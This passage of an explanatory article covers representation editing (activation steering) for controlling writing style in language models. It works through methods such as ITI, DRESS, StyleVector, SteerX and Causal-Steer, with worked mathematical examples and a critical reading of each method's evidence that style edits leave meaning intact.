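# Controlling writing style in language models by editing a style subspace

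## How a model's style is edited from inside, and why meaning shifts with it

Representation editing, which many papers call activation steering, changes what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes while writing. It leaves the model's weights (the parameters learned in training) and the user's question unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful and to make them write in a chosen style, such as that of Shakespeare's plays. However, edits meant to change the style tend to change what the answer says as well.

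In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a small example of this. They asked Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an open model, "Which of these tourist attractions is the most visited?" without listing any attractions. The unedited model replied that it needed to know which attractions the user meant. When edited with an older method, inference-time intervention (ITI), the model answered in a Shakespearean voice and offered the Great Wall of China, the Colosseum and a royal park in London. With their own method, DRESS, the answer was just as archaic ("Verily, the statement thou presenteth is incomplete") but still asked for the missing information.

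This is one example selected for the paper that introduced DRESS, and even here the DRESS answer doesn't perfectly match the unedited model's. The unedited answer is a request for a list or some details, while the DRESS answer is a request for "a land or region". Still, a check on style alone would miss the error in the ITI answer, which sounds right but answers a question that nobody can answer as posed.

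### What counts as style

Style is usually defined as the way a text expresses its meaning. "Come and sit!" and "Please consider taking a seat" mean the same thing but differ in formality. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition from work of the 1980s, and Ma and colleagues also adopt it.

Much of the research uses a looser definition of style, which counts whatever differs between two sets of texts. This suits machine learning, which needs large labelled collections, but it also counts differences in content as style. For example, favourable and unfavourable restaurant reviews differ in what the reviewers think, and Jin and colleagues list sentiment as a content preference, separate from style features such as formality. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) likewise criticises labels taken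 from metadata because they often mix style with content.

Some properties are borderline cases of style even under the strict definition. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) marks several styles as "on the fence" because changing them loses a good deal of content. One of its examples for personality pairs a money-minded remark, "I would totally pay $100 for this plate", with an optimistic one, "It will taste positively wonderful", and few readers would call the two paraphrases. Complexity raises a similar problem, since a simpler version of a medical leaflet usually drops some qualifications.

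Emotion is even harder to edit without changing meaning. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) compares style to a filter over unchanged facts, and counts emotion and persona as styles. The comparison fits formality better than emotion. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which the same group asked a model for a personal anecdote about a vacation. Editing towards positive sentiment produced a story about a happy family trip to the beach, while editing towards negative sentiment produced one about racist abuse and a physical attack. No method could have kept the meaning fixed, because sentiment is partly a matter of meaning. Shakespearean English is easier to separate from meaning, since a modern version of a line can say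 nearly the same thing.

### Where the edit enters the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. Each token starts out as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in, and the final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The vector computed at one place in the model for one token is called an activation. In Alpaca-7B, the model that Konen and colleagues edited, a layer's activation has 4,096 numbers.

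Each layer contains a few dozen attention heads, units that work in parallel and gather information from earlier tokens. A head has its own small activation, of 128 numbers in a model of this size. The head's output matrix converts those 128 numbers into 4,096, and the layer adds up the results from all its heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, the paper that introduced ITI, give this step as a formula, which in slightly shortened notation reads

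$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\, u_l^h$$

Here $x_l$ is the token's vector as it enters layer $l$, $u_l^h$ is the activation of head $h$, and $Q_l^h$ is that head's output matrix. (The formula leaves out the layer's other half, a block that processes each token separately.) The edit adds a steering vector $v_l^h$ to the head's activation before the matrix acts:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \left(u_l^h + v_l^h\right)$$

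The vector $v_l^h$ is zero for heads that the editor leaves unchanged. DRESS makes its edit at the same point, before the output matrix, where an editor can still measure separately whether each head's activation is related to style. After the output matrix, the heads' contributions are combined in a single sum.

The edit carries forward because later layers compute from the altered vector and each new token becomes input for the next. In the tourist example, the opening words largely determine whether the reply asks a question or gives an answer, so an edit that changes that choice also changes the rest of the reply.

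These lists can be treated as arrows, which is why one can speak of "directions" in a model. A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 128 numbers is an arrow in a space with 128 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction, whatever their lengths. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones. Moving along one direction doesn't change the position along a perpendicular one, so anyone editing style would like style and meaning to be perpendicular. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few chosen directions. For example, two directions along a tabletop can be combined to reach any point on the tabletop, but not the rest of the room.

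Cosine similarity can also compare whole texts. A separate model turns each text into one vector, called a text embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Ma and colleagues estimate how much meaning survived an edit from the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the edited and unedited answers.

The overlap between a model's directions for style and meaning has to be measured. There is some mathematical reason to hope it is small, since two directions picked at random in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.1 of zero, and with more dimensions they come closer to perpendicular. Ma and colleagues base DRESS on a version of this idea, that the directions for different functions of a very large network should be nearly perpendicular. But a model's directions for style and meaning aren't random picks, because it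 learns both from the same texts, where the two often go together.

### The simplest steering vector

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to run a set of styled texts and a set of plain texts through the model, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{u}^{+} - \bar{u}^{-}$$

The edit then adds $\alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them, including differences nobody intended.

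Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first rising with archaic wording and the second with talk of war. The styled texts are speeches from Shakespeare's history plays, with average activation (5, 5), and the plain texts are modern replies to customers, with average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (4, 3). It has length 5, so its cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 with the archaic direction and 3/5 = 0.6 with the war direction. If the model's activation is (1, 1) while it answers a question about a late parcel, adding the vector gives (5, 4), which is as archaic as the plays and nearly as warlike. Adding it at half strength gives (3, 2.5), which is less archaic and less warlike. No value of $\alpha$ adds archaic wording without also adding talk of war, because $\alpha$ scales both components of the vector by the same factor.

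Better examples would help. If the plain texts were modern paraphrases of the same speeches, with average (1, 5), the vector would be (4, 0). An editor who knew the war direction could also remove that component from (4, 3) and get the same vector, but the directions in a real model aren't labeled. A worse problem is that the model itself might represent archaic wording along a direction such as (4, 1). Even perfectly matched texts would then yield a vector with some war in it, because the overlap, or entanglement, is in the model rather than the examples.

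Konen and colleagues found that editing style can also change meaning. They built a vector for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews and asked the edited model what a day in a typical family looked like in 1980. It described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of flavours at dinner. Subtracting the negative reviews, which were also about restaurants, should have removed the restaurant theme from the vector. Food probably remained because satisfied customers write more about it than dissatisfied ones do.

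Steering a model's other behaviours can also change its style. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for 11 behaviours with no obvious tie to style, such as seeking wealth or preferring an immediate reward. They applied the vectors to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and had another model score the resulting texts on 15 features, including formality and use of evidence. The feature shifted by a statistically significant amount in 424 of 495 tests (86%). Most of the tests used hundreds of questions, so even small shifts could be significant, and the figure is better evidence that the side effects are widespread than that they are large. For six of the features, they then added a second vector to push the feature back. This undid about 78% of the shifts and kept the intended behaviour in about 93% of the texts, which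 suggests that the properties are at least partly separable.

Matching the topic may not be enough, either. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits from answers to general questions, such as how to make good coffee. The texts with and without each trait answered the same pool of questions. When the researchers applied the vectors to summaries and emails, many traits came out much weaker. They suggest that a vector picks up aspects of a trait that depend on the task. Part of the drop may come from scoring, since they used different judges and scales for the two settings.

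### From rewriting sentences to editing activations

Attempts to change style while keeping meaning predate steering. In text style transfer, a system rewrites an existing sentence in a different style. Researchers began using neural networks for this in 2017, and many of the early systems tried to split a sentence's internal representation into a style part and a content part, for instance by training the content part until a classifier could no longer detect the style from it. Troiano and colleagues recount that other researchers gave up on the split because they considered it both hard to achieve and unnecessary. The debate over style subspaces is largely the same debate about separating style from content, now applied to much larger networks.

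A steered chatbot's answer is judged for faithfulness against the answer the unedited model would have given, whether or not that answer was good, because there is no source sentence to compare it with.

Diallo and colleagues trace steering vectors to work from 2022 that trained a separate vector for each target sentence, followed by work that took the difference between the activations for two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Konen and colleagues extended this subtraction to labelled collections of restaurant reviews, Reddit comments sorted into six emotions, and Shakespearean lines with modern translations. Their vector for a style is the mean activation of its texts minus the mean for all the other styles in the collection, and they added it to three whole layers. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per collection, compared with 100 to 150 hours for training vectors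 sentence by sentence. The recorded vectors also steered sentiment more strongly than the trained ones.

The researchers tested 50 factual prompts and 49 subjective ones. The tone of the factual answers hardly changed, which the researchers welcome. This is weak evidence that editing style preserves meaning, because a question like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" leaves little room for any change. When the edit was too strong, the text stopped making sense, in one case becoming a string of "sadly sadly sadly". In the 2026 follow-up, 190 people rated texts from a newer model. As the strength rose, they perceived the intended emotion more strongly for five of the six emotions (surprise was the exception). The strength also clearly affected how comprehensible they found the text.

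ITI, from 2023, is more selective about where it edits. Li and colleagues built it to make models truthful, and its use for style came later. For every attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activation whether an answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's activations along a "truthful" direction, in proportion to how much those activations normally vary along it.

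The researchers compared several candidate directions on LLaMA-7B, using a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness so that a model can't score well by declining to answer. The unedited model scored 30.5%. Editing along a random direction gave 31.2%, the direction found by the probe's classifier gave 34.8%, and the simple difference of means described earlier gave 42.3%. The choice of heads also mattered, since editing all of them reached only 35.4% at the best strength. On Alpaca, the full method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

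To use ITI for style, one trains the probes to tell styled answers from plain ones and shifts the chosen heads towards the styled ones. This method produced the Great Wall answer. It leaves out heads that have little to do with style, but it shifts each chosen head along a single direction, so any topic or attitude that direction carries shifts too. DRESS also selects heads, but within each one it limits the edit to a few directions that dominate the style differences, and it varies the size of the edit from token to token. Of the later papers, *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) argues that one direction is enough for a chat style, while *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) holds that truthfulness needs its own protected subspace.

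### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

One alternative to editing a model's internals is to describe the style in the prompt and include a few examples. Ma and colleagues object that a description captures a style poorly and that many examples make the prompt too long to work well. Konen and colleagues add that a prompt changes the style in steps ("positive", "very positive"), whereas a steering strength can take any value. Another alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights by training on styled text, but it needs a separate training run for every style, which is a burden for a game with dozens of characters.

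Prompting works better than these objections suggest. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a prompt with three examples did better overall than most of the older editing methods. On LLaMA-3-8B, it produced Shakespearean English in 99.8% of answers, according to a style classifier. For the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel, it reached only 38.8%, compared with 85.3% for DRESS. Ma and colleagues attribute the low score to the model probably having seen little text of that kind in training. On Qwen, increasing the number of examples from 3 to about 40 lowered the share of answers in the novel's style from 93.0% to 83.8%. The case for editing is therefore strongest for styles that a model can't already produce on request. Editing also requires access to the model's activations, which people who use a model only through a company's interface don't have.

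## Getting examples that differ in style but not in content

Subtracting the activations of plain texts from those of styled texts keeps every consistent difference between them, including differences in content. The ideal data is therefore a large set of contrast pairs, each made of two texts that mean the same thing and differ only in style. People rarely write the same thing in two styles, so researchers have to produce the missing text in each pair or use methods that don't need pairs.

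A simple formula shows which flaws in the pairs matter most. The difference vector for pair $i$ is the activation for the styled text minus the activation for the plain one, and one can think of it as a sum of three parts:

$$\delta_i = s + c + \epsilon_i$$

Here $s$ is the style difference that all the pairs share, $c$ is any content difference that they all share, and $\epsilon_i$ is any difference specific to pair $i$. If the $\epsilon_i$ are unrelated to each other, averaging over 4,000 pairs shrinks their contribution by a factor of about 63 (the square root of 4,000), but it doesn't shrink $c$. So a rewriter who occasionally misreads a line has little effect on the average, while one who always makes the speaker more polite adds politeness to the vector.

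Content differences between paired texts are a bigger problem for a method that keeps several directions, as DRESS does, than for one that averages the difference vectors. DRESS finds the directions along which the difference vectors are largest, and opposite deviations don't cancel in that calculation. If half the pairs shift 3 units towards talk of war and the other half shift 3 units away from it, the average shift is 0 but the average squared shift is 9. DRESS also uses the same pairs to train the probes that select attention heads, to find the directions within each head, and to set the strength of the edit. None of these steps can reveal a flaw in the pairs, because each one counts any difference between the two texts as style.

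### Having a model rewrite the text

For the Shakespearean style, Ma and colleagues took two-line exchanges from the plays and treated the first line as a question and the second as a styled answer. They then prompted GPT-4 to rewrite each answer in modern English, keeping the meaning, removing Shakespeare's characteristics and transforming the sentence as a whole instead of word by word. For *Dream of the Red Chamber*, they did the same with dialogue from the novel and from its film and television scripts.

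These exchanges have a drawback, which is that the "questions" are themselves lines of old dialogue and look nothing like what people ask a chatbot. The researchers therefore added ordinary questions and answers from MOSS, a general chatbot dataset. Here GPT-4 worked in the opposite direction and rewrote the plain answers in the target style, with a few real lines as examples. The Shakespeare training set has 2,038 pairs from the plays and 1,960 general ones, and the *Dream of the Red Chamber* set has 2,589 and 1,500. (The total printed for Shakespeare, 4,098, is 100 more than the sum of its parts.)

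Some rewrites change the meaning. In *King Lear*, a steward complains that he is "scarce in breath", and the reply begins "No Maruell, you haue so bestir'd your valour", mockingly blaming his breathlessness on his valour. GPT-4's version begins "No wonder you've been acting so brave", which no longer explains why he is out of breath. If such errors are random, they mostly average out across examples.

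The general pairs show a more consistent shift. In one, the "technology" that powers a city becomes "magick" in the Shakespearean version. In another, a budget of $2,000 becomes "a purse of two thousand crowns". GPT-4 imitated a period as well as a manner of speaking. If many of the pairs swap modern things for old ones, the swap is part of $c$, and averaging over more pairs will not remove it.

The edited model does something similar. Ma and colleagues gave both the unedited and edited models a message from a 35-year-old named John, asking which medical questions they would like to ask him. The unedited model replied that it had no authority to ask any. The model edited with DRESS asked whether his blood was hot or cold and whether phlegm was blocking his lungs. The pairs may not be the cause, since old English and old medicine could be linked in the model itself.

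GPT-4 wrote about half of the styled answers as imitations, so the target style is partly GPT-4's version of Shakespeare. Six of the ten Shakespearean DRESS answers that the researchers print open with "Verily", which characters in the plays say much less often. Their style classifier is unlikely to penalize this, because it was also trained on styled and plain answers, and any cue that separates the two sets will raise its score.

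The method seems to need only a few dozen pairs to find a style. When the researchers cut the training set for *Dream of the Red Chamber* to 1%, or about 40 pairs, style intensity fell only from 97.0% to 96.5%, and semantic preservation fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Fluency, which is scored higher when the text is more predictable to the unedited model, fell the most, from 42.4% to 37.0%. The rest of the roughly 4,000 pairs may mostly help to cancel what isn't style. This fits the averaging argument, but it is one experiment on one style.

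Rewriting works with little data, but its quality depends on the rewriter, whose tendencies are hard to see in any single pair. Some researchers ask for rewrites that vary only one aspect of style, and others remove facts before extracting a vector.

### Comparing a person's writing with a neutral answer

When the target is one person's style, the styled half already exists, and only the plain half is missing. In StyleVector, a method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, the plain half comes from a model that does the same task without knowing the person. If a user wrote a headline for an article, for example, GPT-3.5 writes another headline for that article. The model to be steered, Llama-2-7B-chat, then reads both versions, and the style vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token:

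$$v_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the task, $y_i$ is what user $u$ wrote, $\hat{y}_i$ is the neutral answer, and $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer. When the model writes for this user, the method adds a multiple of $v_u$ to that layer's activation for every new token. It stores one vector per user, which takes about 1/1,700 of the space of a fine-tuned add-on.

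The researchers measured how many words and phrases the output shared with the user's own text. StyleVector beat retrieval and fine-tuning on all six tasks, though by very different margins. On one of the two overlap scores, it improved on the unedited model by 25.8% for titles of scholarly papers, 12.8% for paraphrased tweets, 3.2% for news headlines and 0.2% for abstracts.

Giving both writers the same task fixes the topic but not what they say about it. For example, one user writes headlines about child safety, and the tokens in them closest to the style vector are a colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". For an article about teenagers online, the unedited model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", while the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon is plainly style, but offering tips and addressing them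 to parents is at least partly a choice about content.

As a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues also had a GPT model rewrite this user's old headlines without colons, then recomputed the vector. The new vector produced the headline "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". When they added exclamation marks to the old headlines, the generated headline ended in one too. The vector clearly responds to style when content stays fixed. But the article was on the user's usual subject and its opening mentioned "a few tips", so the example can't show whether the vector also carries the subject. Steering a headline about interest rates with the same vector would be a better test.

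Another unwanted difference is that a person wrote one text in every pair and GPT-3.5 wrote the other. Probes could distinguish users' texts from neutral answers at every layer, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the model encodes personal style throughout. But a probe could do as well by detecting GPT-3.5's writing, and the researchers didn't report probing one user's texts against another's. Part of the vector is still personal. When they grouped many users' vectors, users in one group often opened headlines with a number and closed them with a bracketed note, while users in another joined parts of a headline with dashes.

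The researchers concede that simple subtraction may not be the best way to separate style from content. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, argue that such vectors keep traces of topic and length. When they altered users' histories so that the two sides of the comparison differed sharply in topic or length, performance on headlines dropped less if they extracted style with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The smaller drop doesn't prove that only style remains. Their method, GLASS, does better than StyleVector on most measures, but it relies most on an average over the user's texts with no neutral baseline subtracted, so a favourite topic could well remain in it.

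SteerX filters the user's texts instead. For each token of a text, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, ask how much more probable it becomes once a model has seen the user's other texts:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(h^t \mid \text{other texts}, C) - \log p(h^t \mid C)$$

Here $h^t$ is the token and $C$ is the task. For reviews, the method keeps tokens with $\Delta_t$ of at least 1, which (with natural logarithms) means that the user's other texts make the token at least about 2.7 times as probable. Another model then turns these tokens into a fluent description of the user. The final vector mixes the StyleVector difference with a new difference, which is the activation for this description minus the activation for the neutral answer. The new difference gets 60% of the weight for reviews and 90% for Reddit posts.

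The filter improved on StyleVector in 12 of 16 comparisons (two models, two tasks and four scores), but the gains were mostly small. On METEOR, the overlap score that Zhao and colleagues treat as their main one, the largest gain was from 0.190 to 0.194, and one model's score on reviews fell slightly. The gains were larger when they applied the filter to a different method, which adjusts the model's word probabilities directly.

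The filter finds what is typical of a user, including favourite subjects. If someone reviews a lot of films about dogs, their other reviews make the word "dog" more probable. The researchers made this worse by picking the two past texts most similar in meaning to the current request. The description is also an odd source for an activation. One description reads in part "Their reviews often include quantifiable observations, such as star ratings", which is about the user's style but isn't written in it.

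Mixing style with content need not be a problem for personalized text, since people may well want an assistant to pick up their interests as well as their punctuation. Scores based on overlap with the user's real text rise when either one matches, so they provide little evidence about whether an edit would preserve the meaning of an answer.

### Running the same text through two versions of a model

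Another approach is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) fine-tunes a model towards a style, then records how its activations differ from the original model's on the same text. The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each style gets its own addition, and the formal and informal training texts need not match in content.

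During training, a contrastive loss pushes the model to represent texts of the same style alike. For the formal style it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_a, h_p)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_a, h_p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\text{sim}(h_a, h_n)/\tau}}$$

averaged over the training texts. Here $h_a$ and $h_p$ are the model's representations of two formal texts, each $h_n$ is that of an informal one, sim is their similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to it. With a single informal text that is exactly as similar to $h_a$ as the formal one, the loss is about 0.69. It approaches 0 as the two formal texts become much more similar to each other than to the informal one.

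After training, both versions of the model process the same text $d_i$. The difference vector at layer $l$ is

$$\Delta v_i = f_l(M_{\text{formal}}, d_i) - f_l(M_{\text{base}}, d_i)$$

where $f_l$ averages the activations over the tokens of the answer. (The activations come from the part of the layer that processes each token separately, not from attention heads.) Whatever the text is about, it is about the same thing on both sides. The researchers do the same for the informal style, flip the sign of those vectors and pool the two sets.

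They then reduce each vector to 8 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They take the geometric median of the reduced vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They use it instead of the mean because a few extreme vectors hardly move it. For the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40, the mean is 11.6 but the geometric median is 5. Converting the median back to the original number of dimensions gives the steering vector.

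Wang and colleagues assume that each difference vector is one fixed style vector plus noise that depends on the content, which makes the PCA step puzzling. PCA usually measures variation around the average, and a fixed style vector doesn't vary. For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) share the 4 and differ only in the second number, so keeping one component would discard the shared part and keep the noise. The step makes more sense if some texts express the style more strongly than others, because then the style varies too.

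Using examples that differ in style but not in content seems to help in practice. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time while steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards more complex or simpler explanations. GPT-4.1 scored the difficulty of the answers from 1 to 10, so a higher score is better for complex explanations and a lower score is better for simple ones.

| Version | Complex: fluency | Complex: accuracy | Complex: difficulty | Simple: fluency | Simple: accuracy | Simple: difficulty |
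|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.35 | 8.59 | 8.42 | 8.41 | 6.85 | 2.77 |
| No contrastive loss | 8.24 | 8.50 | 8.24 | 8.31 | 6.87 | 3.01 |
| No difference between models | 8.21 | 7.95 | 7.90 | 8.50 | 6.67 | 2.85 |
| Last token instead of average | 7.41 | 7.28 | 4.26 | 8.94 | 8.24 | 4.73 |
| No PCA | 8.18 | 8.27 | 8.18 | 7.31 | 5.20 | 2.81 |
| Mean instead of geometric median | 8.28 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.36 | 6.61 | 2.82 |

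Averaging over tokens matters most by far. Without it, the edit barely separates complex answers from simple ones. PCA mainly preserves the quality of the simple answers. Taking the difference between the two models, which is the method's central idea, makes complex answers about half a point more difficult and simple ones less than a tenth of a point easier.

A mean-difference vector also came close to Causal-Steer once the researchers averaged it over tokens, with difficulty scores of 8.00 and 2.85. Human annotators saw a bigger gap than GPT-4.1 did. Three of them compared answers to 50 questions from three methods, and they chose Causal-Steer's complex answer as the best 65.3% of the time and the mean difference's 23.3% of the time. They judged style and overall quality together, so this doesn't show which vector contains less content.

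Holding the text fixed removes its content from the comparison, but training may also have encoded content in the weight change. Wang and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss prevents this by forcing the model to suppress whatever doesn't separate the two styles. This works only if the formal and informal texts don't also differ in topic. If the formal texts were about banking and the informal ones about football, the model could lower the loss just as well by learning the topic.

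The training details don't settle whether the method keeps content out. The contrastive loss has a weight of only 0.05, so most of the training signal presumably comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards a model for reproducing what the training texts say as well as how they say it. In one variant, the researchers dropped the contrastive loss and trained on simple answers alone. Its difficulty scores were almost the same as the full method's (8.40 and 2.80), so the loss is unlikely to be what keeps content out. Two of the three datasets, for formality and toxicity, also consist of matched pairs, which already control for topic, so a harder test would use texts on plainly different subjects.

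Wang and colleagues compared Causal-Steer with a method that interpolates between fine-tuned versions of the model. That method's answers were about 100 tokens long, like its training data, while other methods produced about 500. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to separate style from content in fine-tuning. This gives some reason to worry about Causal-Steer, whose vector also comes from fine-tuning, although reducing the whole weight change to one direction per layer evidently discards much of what the model learned, including the answer length.

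Some of the steered answers differ in substance. The model was asked whether electric and magnetic fields influence time and space. In its more complex settings, it answered that the fields' energy helps to curve spacetime. In the simple setting, it answered that a charge at rest has no direct effect on spacetime that would change ordinary measurements, but wrote a few lines later that electricity and magnetism "curve spacetime slightly". In a German test of formality, the informal answer to a question about the next financial crisis mentioned toys, kindergarten friends and a giant sandcastle. The vector may be adding childhood themes as well as informality, or the model's German may be deteriorating at that steering strength.

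### Sampling many answers to one prompt

The last approach compares a model's different answers to the same prompt, and uses no pairs, style labels or fine-tuning. The answers differ somewhat because the model picks each token partly at random. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had models answer each prompt 30 times, at a setting that increases this randomness. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, giving 30 vectors per prompt, and used PCA to find the two directions along which these varied most. To see what a direction did, they steered the model both ways along it and had another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, name the difference in one word, such as "Formality".

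To check the results, the researchers asked eight people which "magic sliders" they would want for controlling the style of answers to 20 prompts, which ranged from describing a thunderstorm to congratulating colleagues on a successful project launch. A discovered direction counted as a match if its label's embedding was similar enough to that of a requested slider. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the directions matched, on average over nine repetitions. When the researchers applied PCA to embeddings of the finished texts instead of the model's activations, only 38.4% matched, and the directions mostly tracked features like length and shared vocabulary. The activations therefore seem to hold stylistic information that is harder to get from the text.

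The 72.8% depends on a lenient standard, however. "Snarkiness" counts as a match for "Sarcasm", which seems fair, but each label could also match any of about 31 requests, since eight people asked for nearly four sliders each. In a single repetition, 62.5% of labels matched at the usual threshold and 25% matched a request exactly. The researchers report no match rate for randomly chosen style words, which would show how many matches to expect by chance.

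This method doesn't keep the content fixed. Thirty conversations between a mentor and a discouraged student will differ in what the student has failed at as well as in tone, and PCA will pick whichever varies more. A direction that mostly changes the subject would still get a stylistic label, because the labelling model was told to name the style and not the subject matter. In a second test, people rated 75.6% of the labels as mostly or highly accurate for the steered texts, which shows that the named style was present but not that everything else stayed the same. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they didn't control for length or formatting. They also found in preliminary tests that vectors from contrast pairs steered more strongly, so the method looks more useful for finding styles to edit than for editing them.

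On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35.3% of the directions matched a request. The largest variation was in structure and format, and many labels described formatting or made little sense. About a third of the directions still matched, which suggests that luck may account for a good part of the other scores. Mallavarapu and Gu attribute the result to the model's training, which they say heavily emphasized strict formatting. They suggest that style may be in smaller components, but they couldn't check because they kept only the top two components for each prompt.

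## Finding the style subspace

Ma and colleagues use their contrast pairs to choose which attention heads DRESS edits and along which directions. Whether the edit preserves meaning depends on how much style and meaning overlap in those directions.

### Choosing the attention heads

DRESS doesn't edit the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Ma and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that attention tends to encode attributes of language while feed-forward blocks tend to do the reasoning. The division can't be strict, since Causal-Steer gets its style vectors from feed-forward blocks.

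To find the heads that respond to style, the researchers run each question through the model twice, once followed by the styled answer and once by the plain one. They record every head's activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. For each head, they train a probe that estimates the probability that the answer was styled:

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot u}}$$

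Here $u$ is the head's activation, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and $\theta \cdot u$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. The researchers train each probe on four fifths of the activations, test it on the rest, and keep the 64 heads with the most accurate probes.

Qwen's published configuration for this 14-billion-parameter model lists 40 layers with 40 heads each, so DRESS edits 4% of the 1,600 heads. The layers' vectors have 5,120 numbers, or 128 per head. In the probing results, every layer was somewhat sensitive to style and none stood out, but only some of the heads within each layer were sensitive.

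High probe accuracy shows that a head's activation carries information about style, but it may also carry information about meaning. A head that responded equally to archaic wording and to topic would still pass the test, because the probe can classify style without using the topic information. With about 1,640 test activations, an accuracy of 95% also has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance may determine which heads fill some of the last of the 64 places.

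Another weak point is that DRESS learns its directions from the last token of each finished answer but applies them to every token the model writes. In Causal-Steer, switching from an average over tokens to the last token removed most of the effect. DRESS evidently still works, so the problem may be smaller in attention heads.

The exact number of heads edited seems to matter little for DRESS. When Ma and colleagues edited more heads, ITI's answers lost meaning and fluency, while DRESS's answers stayed about as good. They attribute this to DRESS choosing directions within each head, which ITI doesn't do. That is plausible, but DRESS also adapts the strength of its edits to each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing directions.

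### Choosing directions within a head

For each of the 64 heads, the researchers stack the difference vectors of all $N$ pairs into a table with one row per pair and 128 columns. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the table as a product of three matrices:

$$\Delta U = \begin{bmatrix} \delta_1^\top \\ \vdots \\ \delta_N^\top \end{bmatrix} = S\,\Sigma\,V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are 128 perpendicular directions of length 1, written $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ in decreasing order. ($S$ records how strongly each pair expresses each direction, and DRESS doesn't use it.) The square of a singular value is the total squared length of the difference vectors along that direction:

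$$\sigma_j^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\delta_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

The styled and plain activations differ most along $v_1$. Among directions perpendicular to $v_1$, they differ most along $v_2$, and so on. The first 16 directions form the head's style subspace, 12.5% of its 128 dimensions. Across the whole model, DRESS can move activations along 1,024 of 204,800 directions, or 0.5%.

Unlike PCA, this calculation doesn't subtract the average difference first. If $\bar\delta$ is that average, then

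$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{N} = (\bar\delta \cdot v_j)^2 + \text{the variance of } \delta_i \cdot v_j$$

A direction can therefore be selected because styled answers consistently differ from plain ones along it, or because that difference varies a lot from pair to pair. Only a consistent difference is a sign of style.

Suppose a head had only three numbers, which rose with archaic wording, talk of war and politeness, and that four pairs gave these difference vectors:

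| Pair | Archaic wording | War | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squares | 40 | 36 | 10 |

Multiplying any two columns of this table row by row and adding the results gives 0, so the singular directions are the three columns. Their singular values are the square roots of the columns' sums of squares, or about 6.3, 6 and 3.2. A subspace of two directions would consist of archaic wording and war. It would include war even though half the pairs add it and half remove it, and leave out politeness even though the styled answers are slightly more polite on average.

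### The subspace as a filter

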